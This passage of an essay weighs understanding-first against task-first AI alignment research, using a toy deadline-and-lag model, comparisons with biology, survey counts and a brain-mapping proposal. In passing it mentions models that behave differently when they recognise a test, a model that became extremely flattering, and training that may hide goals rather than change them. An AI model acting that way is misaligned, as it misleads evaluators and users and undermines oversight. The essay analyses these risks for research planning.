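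The Hindsight teams found several cases in which other experts had disagreed with the approach that eventually succeeded, and the scientist pursuing it had to leave the group and find new funding. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field should have several sources of funding.

### A simple model with a deadline

Kitcher's model has no deadline, and both methods take the same time. The following model adds a deadline and a lag. It is only an illustration with made-up numbers, but it shows which quantities matter most. Suppose the field gives a share *x* of its effort to understanding and the rest to tasks:

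value = pA√x + B√(1 − x)

*A* is the value of putting all the effort into understanding, provided the results come in time, and *B* is the value of putting it all into tasks. The square roots mean that extra effort helps less and less, so doubling the effort on either kind of research raises its value by only 41 per cent. Task-first research is useful immediately, but understanding is useful only after a lag of *L* years. The chance that it comes before the deadline is

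p = e^(−L/M)

where *M* is the mean time until the deadline. This formula assumes that the deadline is equally likely to arrive in any year if it has not arrived already. The value is highest when the next bit of effort would add the same amount to either side, which gives

best share for understanding = (pA)² ÷ ((pA)² + B²)

Suppose understanding would be three times as valuable as task-first research if it arrived in time, so that A = 3B. If the lag is ten years and the mean deadline is five years, *p* is e^(−2), or 0.135. Then *pA* is about 0.41B, and the best share of effort for understanding is 0.165 ÷ 1.165, or 14 per cent.

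| Mean time to deadline | Lag | Chance of arriving in time | Best share for understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 14% | 14% |
| 20 years | 10 years | 61% | 77% |
| 5 years | 3 years | 55% | 73% |

Two people who agree completely about the value of understanding could therefore recommend very different budgets because they expect different deadlines. The last row shows what might happen if AI systems did much of the research and cut the lag to three years. A shorter lag is plausible because AI agents have already written Goodfire's descriptions of neurons. But the best share depends only on the ratio of the lag to the deadline, so it would fall back to 14 per cent if AI also brought the mean deadline forward from five years to 1.5.

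Someone who thinks five and 20 years are equally likely should use the average of the two chances, 37 per cent, which gives a share of 55 per cent. Averaging is also safer than picking one deadline. With a ten-year lag, planning for the wrong one loses 22 per cent of the value that the best split would have produced, whichever one it is. An even split loses 8 per cent if the mean is five years and 4 per cent if it is 20.

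The results are also sensitive to the assumption that A = 3B, a ratio nobody has measured. If the two kinds of research were equally valuable, the best share with a ten-year lag would be 2 per cent for the shorter deadline and 27 per cent for the longer one.

### What the model leaves out

Understanding-first and task-first research help each other. The chemists who found ivacaftor relied on the discovery of the cystic fibrosis gene, and AlphaFold relied on protein structures that biologists had worked out for other reasons. In AI safety, the tools Anthropic now uses to investigate its models came from a team that had spent years trying to explain networks. Task-first research also exposes mistakes in researchers' understanding, as happened when Google DeepMind's researchers tried to use autoencoders as detectors.

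Suppose this mutual help adds B√(x(1 − x)) to the value. The extra term is zero if the field does only one kind of research, and largest if it does equal amounts of both. With a mean deadline of five years and a lag of ten years, the best share for understanding rises from 14 to 36 per cent. The size of the term is arbitrary, but any help of this kind moves the best share towards an even split.

The model also treats researchers as interchangeable. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that scientists are hard to move from one method to another, which makes training and recruitment important. A funder that stopped supporting ambitious interpretability for three years could not expect to restart the work at the same level just by restoring the budget.

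Finally, the deadline in the model does not depend on the research. In reality, a better understanding of neural networks might bring the deadline closer by helping developers build more capable systems. Research of either kind might also give governments convincing evidence of danger and lead them to delay the deadline.

### How AI differs from brains and genomes

The histories of neuroscience and genomics may be a poor guide to the lag in AI safety, because neural networks are much easier to experiment on. Other differences make understanding less durable or affect how much researchers can trust tests.

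| | Brains and genomes | AI models | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Researchers can record only part of what happens in a living brain or cell | Researchers with the weights can read every number | Shorter lag |
| **Experiments** | Slow and costly, and no two animals are identical | Cheap, and researchers can repeat them exactly on the same model | Shorter lag |
| **Change** | Barely changes during a scientist's career | Developers release new models every year | Understanding may go out of date |
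| **Response to tests** | Neurons and genes do not recognise a benchmark | A model may behave differently when it recognises a test | Good scores are less reliable |

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the computer scientist Christopher Potts (2025) thinks the first two differences should make researchers optimistic. People designed and built neural networks, so these should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the project hopeless. But engineers design a network's structure and training, not the mechanisms it learns, and the methods Jonas and Kording tried on a microprocessor fell short even though it was fully designed and they had complete access to it.

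The yearly change in AI models has no good parallel in biology. BCL11A still controlled fetal haemoglobin 16 years after geneticists made the connection, but a circuit in today's model may not exist in next year's. If a finding lost a quarter of its value every year, only 42 per cent (0.75³) would be left after a three-year lag. With a mean deadline of five years, the best share of effort for understanding would then fall from 73 to 33 per cent. General principles should last longer than descriptions of particular models, which would make them more valuable. Task-first results can also go out of date, because a detector for one model may not work on the next.

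Researchers have a reason to look inside a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, but Lindsey's group found with Sonnet 4.5 that doing so does not always require a full explanation.

Potts's plan combines the two approaches. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise. In August 2025 he could not point to a case where interpretability had clearly helped with safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, for example, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. The work on Sonnet 4.5 a month later is at least a partial example of interpretability helping with safety.

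### Where alignment researchers work now

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), by the research group Arb, sorts about 800 links into dozens of research agendas. Among the agendas that study the inside of models, those closer to understanding-first research had many more papers and posts:

| Agenda | Papers and posts |
|---|---|
| **Closer to understanding-first** | |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 44 |
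| Reverse engineering | 33 |
| How models develop during training | 14 |
| The structure of a model's representations | 13 |
| **Closer to task-first** | |
| Steering models through their activations | 15 |
| Monitoring concepts in activations | 11 |
| Detecting lies and deception | 11 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 |

That is 104 against 40, but the grouping is rough. For example, a paper showing that autoencoders make poor detectors might count as work on autoencoders. The review also came out before Anthropic's interpretability team announced its change of priorities.

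Staff numbers give nearly the opposite impression. The review estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on "iterative alignment", or improving models by adjusting them in response to what they do. This is mostly task-first work by companies, and the review lists only 18 papers and posts for it. It estimates that between two and 20 people work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Publications are therefore a poor guide to how the field divides its labour. Interpretability may look dominated by attempts at understanding, but across alignment as a whole, far more people work on making current models behave better.

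All these figures are approximate. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. A commenter found that one entry gave three invented titles for real work and cited a critique that did not exist.

Public information about funding is even less detailed. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, from attacks on models to small networks for interpretability research. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners started a £15 million alignment fund the same year. Neither programme set fixed shares for understanding and tasks, and companies don't publish how they divide their much larger research budgets.

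### Mapping brains to align AI

Some neuroscientists think understanding brains better could also help with alignment. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, Adam Marblestone and E11 Bio's Andrew Payne propose that the US government spend $150 million over five years to map the brains of five small mammals. Their plan closely resembles the one in the July 2026 White House report.

Their argument starts from the observation that animals and AI models both learn from rewards. In mammals, circuits deep in the brain produce several reward signals, some of them competing, that encourage behaviour such as bonding, parenting and play. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. Marblestone and Payne fear this changes what a model does without changing its hidden goals, much as a sociopath can learn to seem cooperative. They hope a map of mammals' reward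 circuits would give developers a better design to copy.

The five animals would be a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Comparing them might show which circuits are associated with which social instincts. A new non-profit organisation would map the male mouse by the end of the second year, label its reward circuits in the third, and then add the other animals. It would spend about $50 million on equipment and $100 million on running costs.

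The budget assumes that mapping a whole mouse brain will soon cost about $30 million. Like Payne's earlier forecast, this would require software to replace nearly all human proofreading. Researchers would then have to work out what the mapped circuits compute. As with the worm, the wiring alone may not be enough, especially for drives that depend on slow chemical signals. Marblestone and Payne plan to label cell types and the main chemicals that neurons release, which would help, but their milestones don't include recording the circuits' activity.

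Developers would then have to turn the findings into a training method that works on a very different kind of network. Copying these mammalian circuits might not make AI safe, since humans have them and still deceive and kill one another. If the maps took five years and the training method another five, then in the simple model above the method would have a 14 per cent chance of being ready before a deadline that is five years away on average, and a 61 per cent chance if the average were 20 years.

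The project is therefore a weak candidate for money that alignment researchers could otherwise use soon. At $150 million, it would cost nearly four times as much as Open Philanthropy's 2025 programme. But Marblestone and Payne want Congress to give the NSF new money for it, and the maps could help medicine even if they never help with AI. If the money would not otherwise go to alignment, Kitcher's argument for backing a few unlikely approaches applies.
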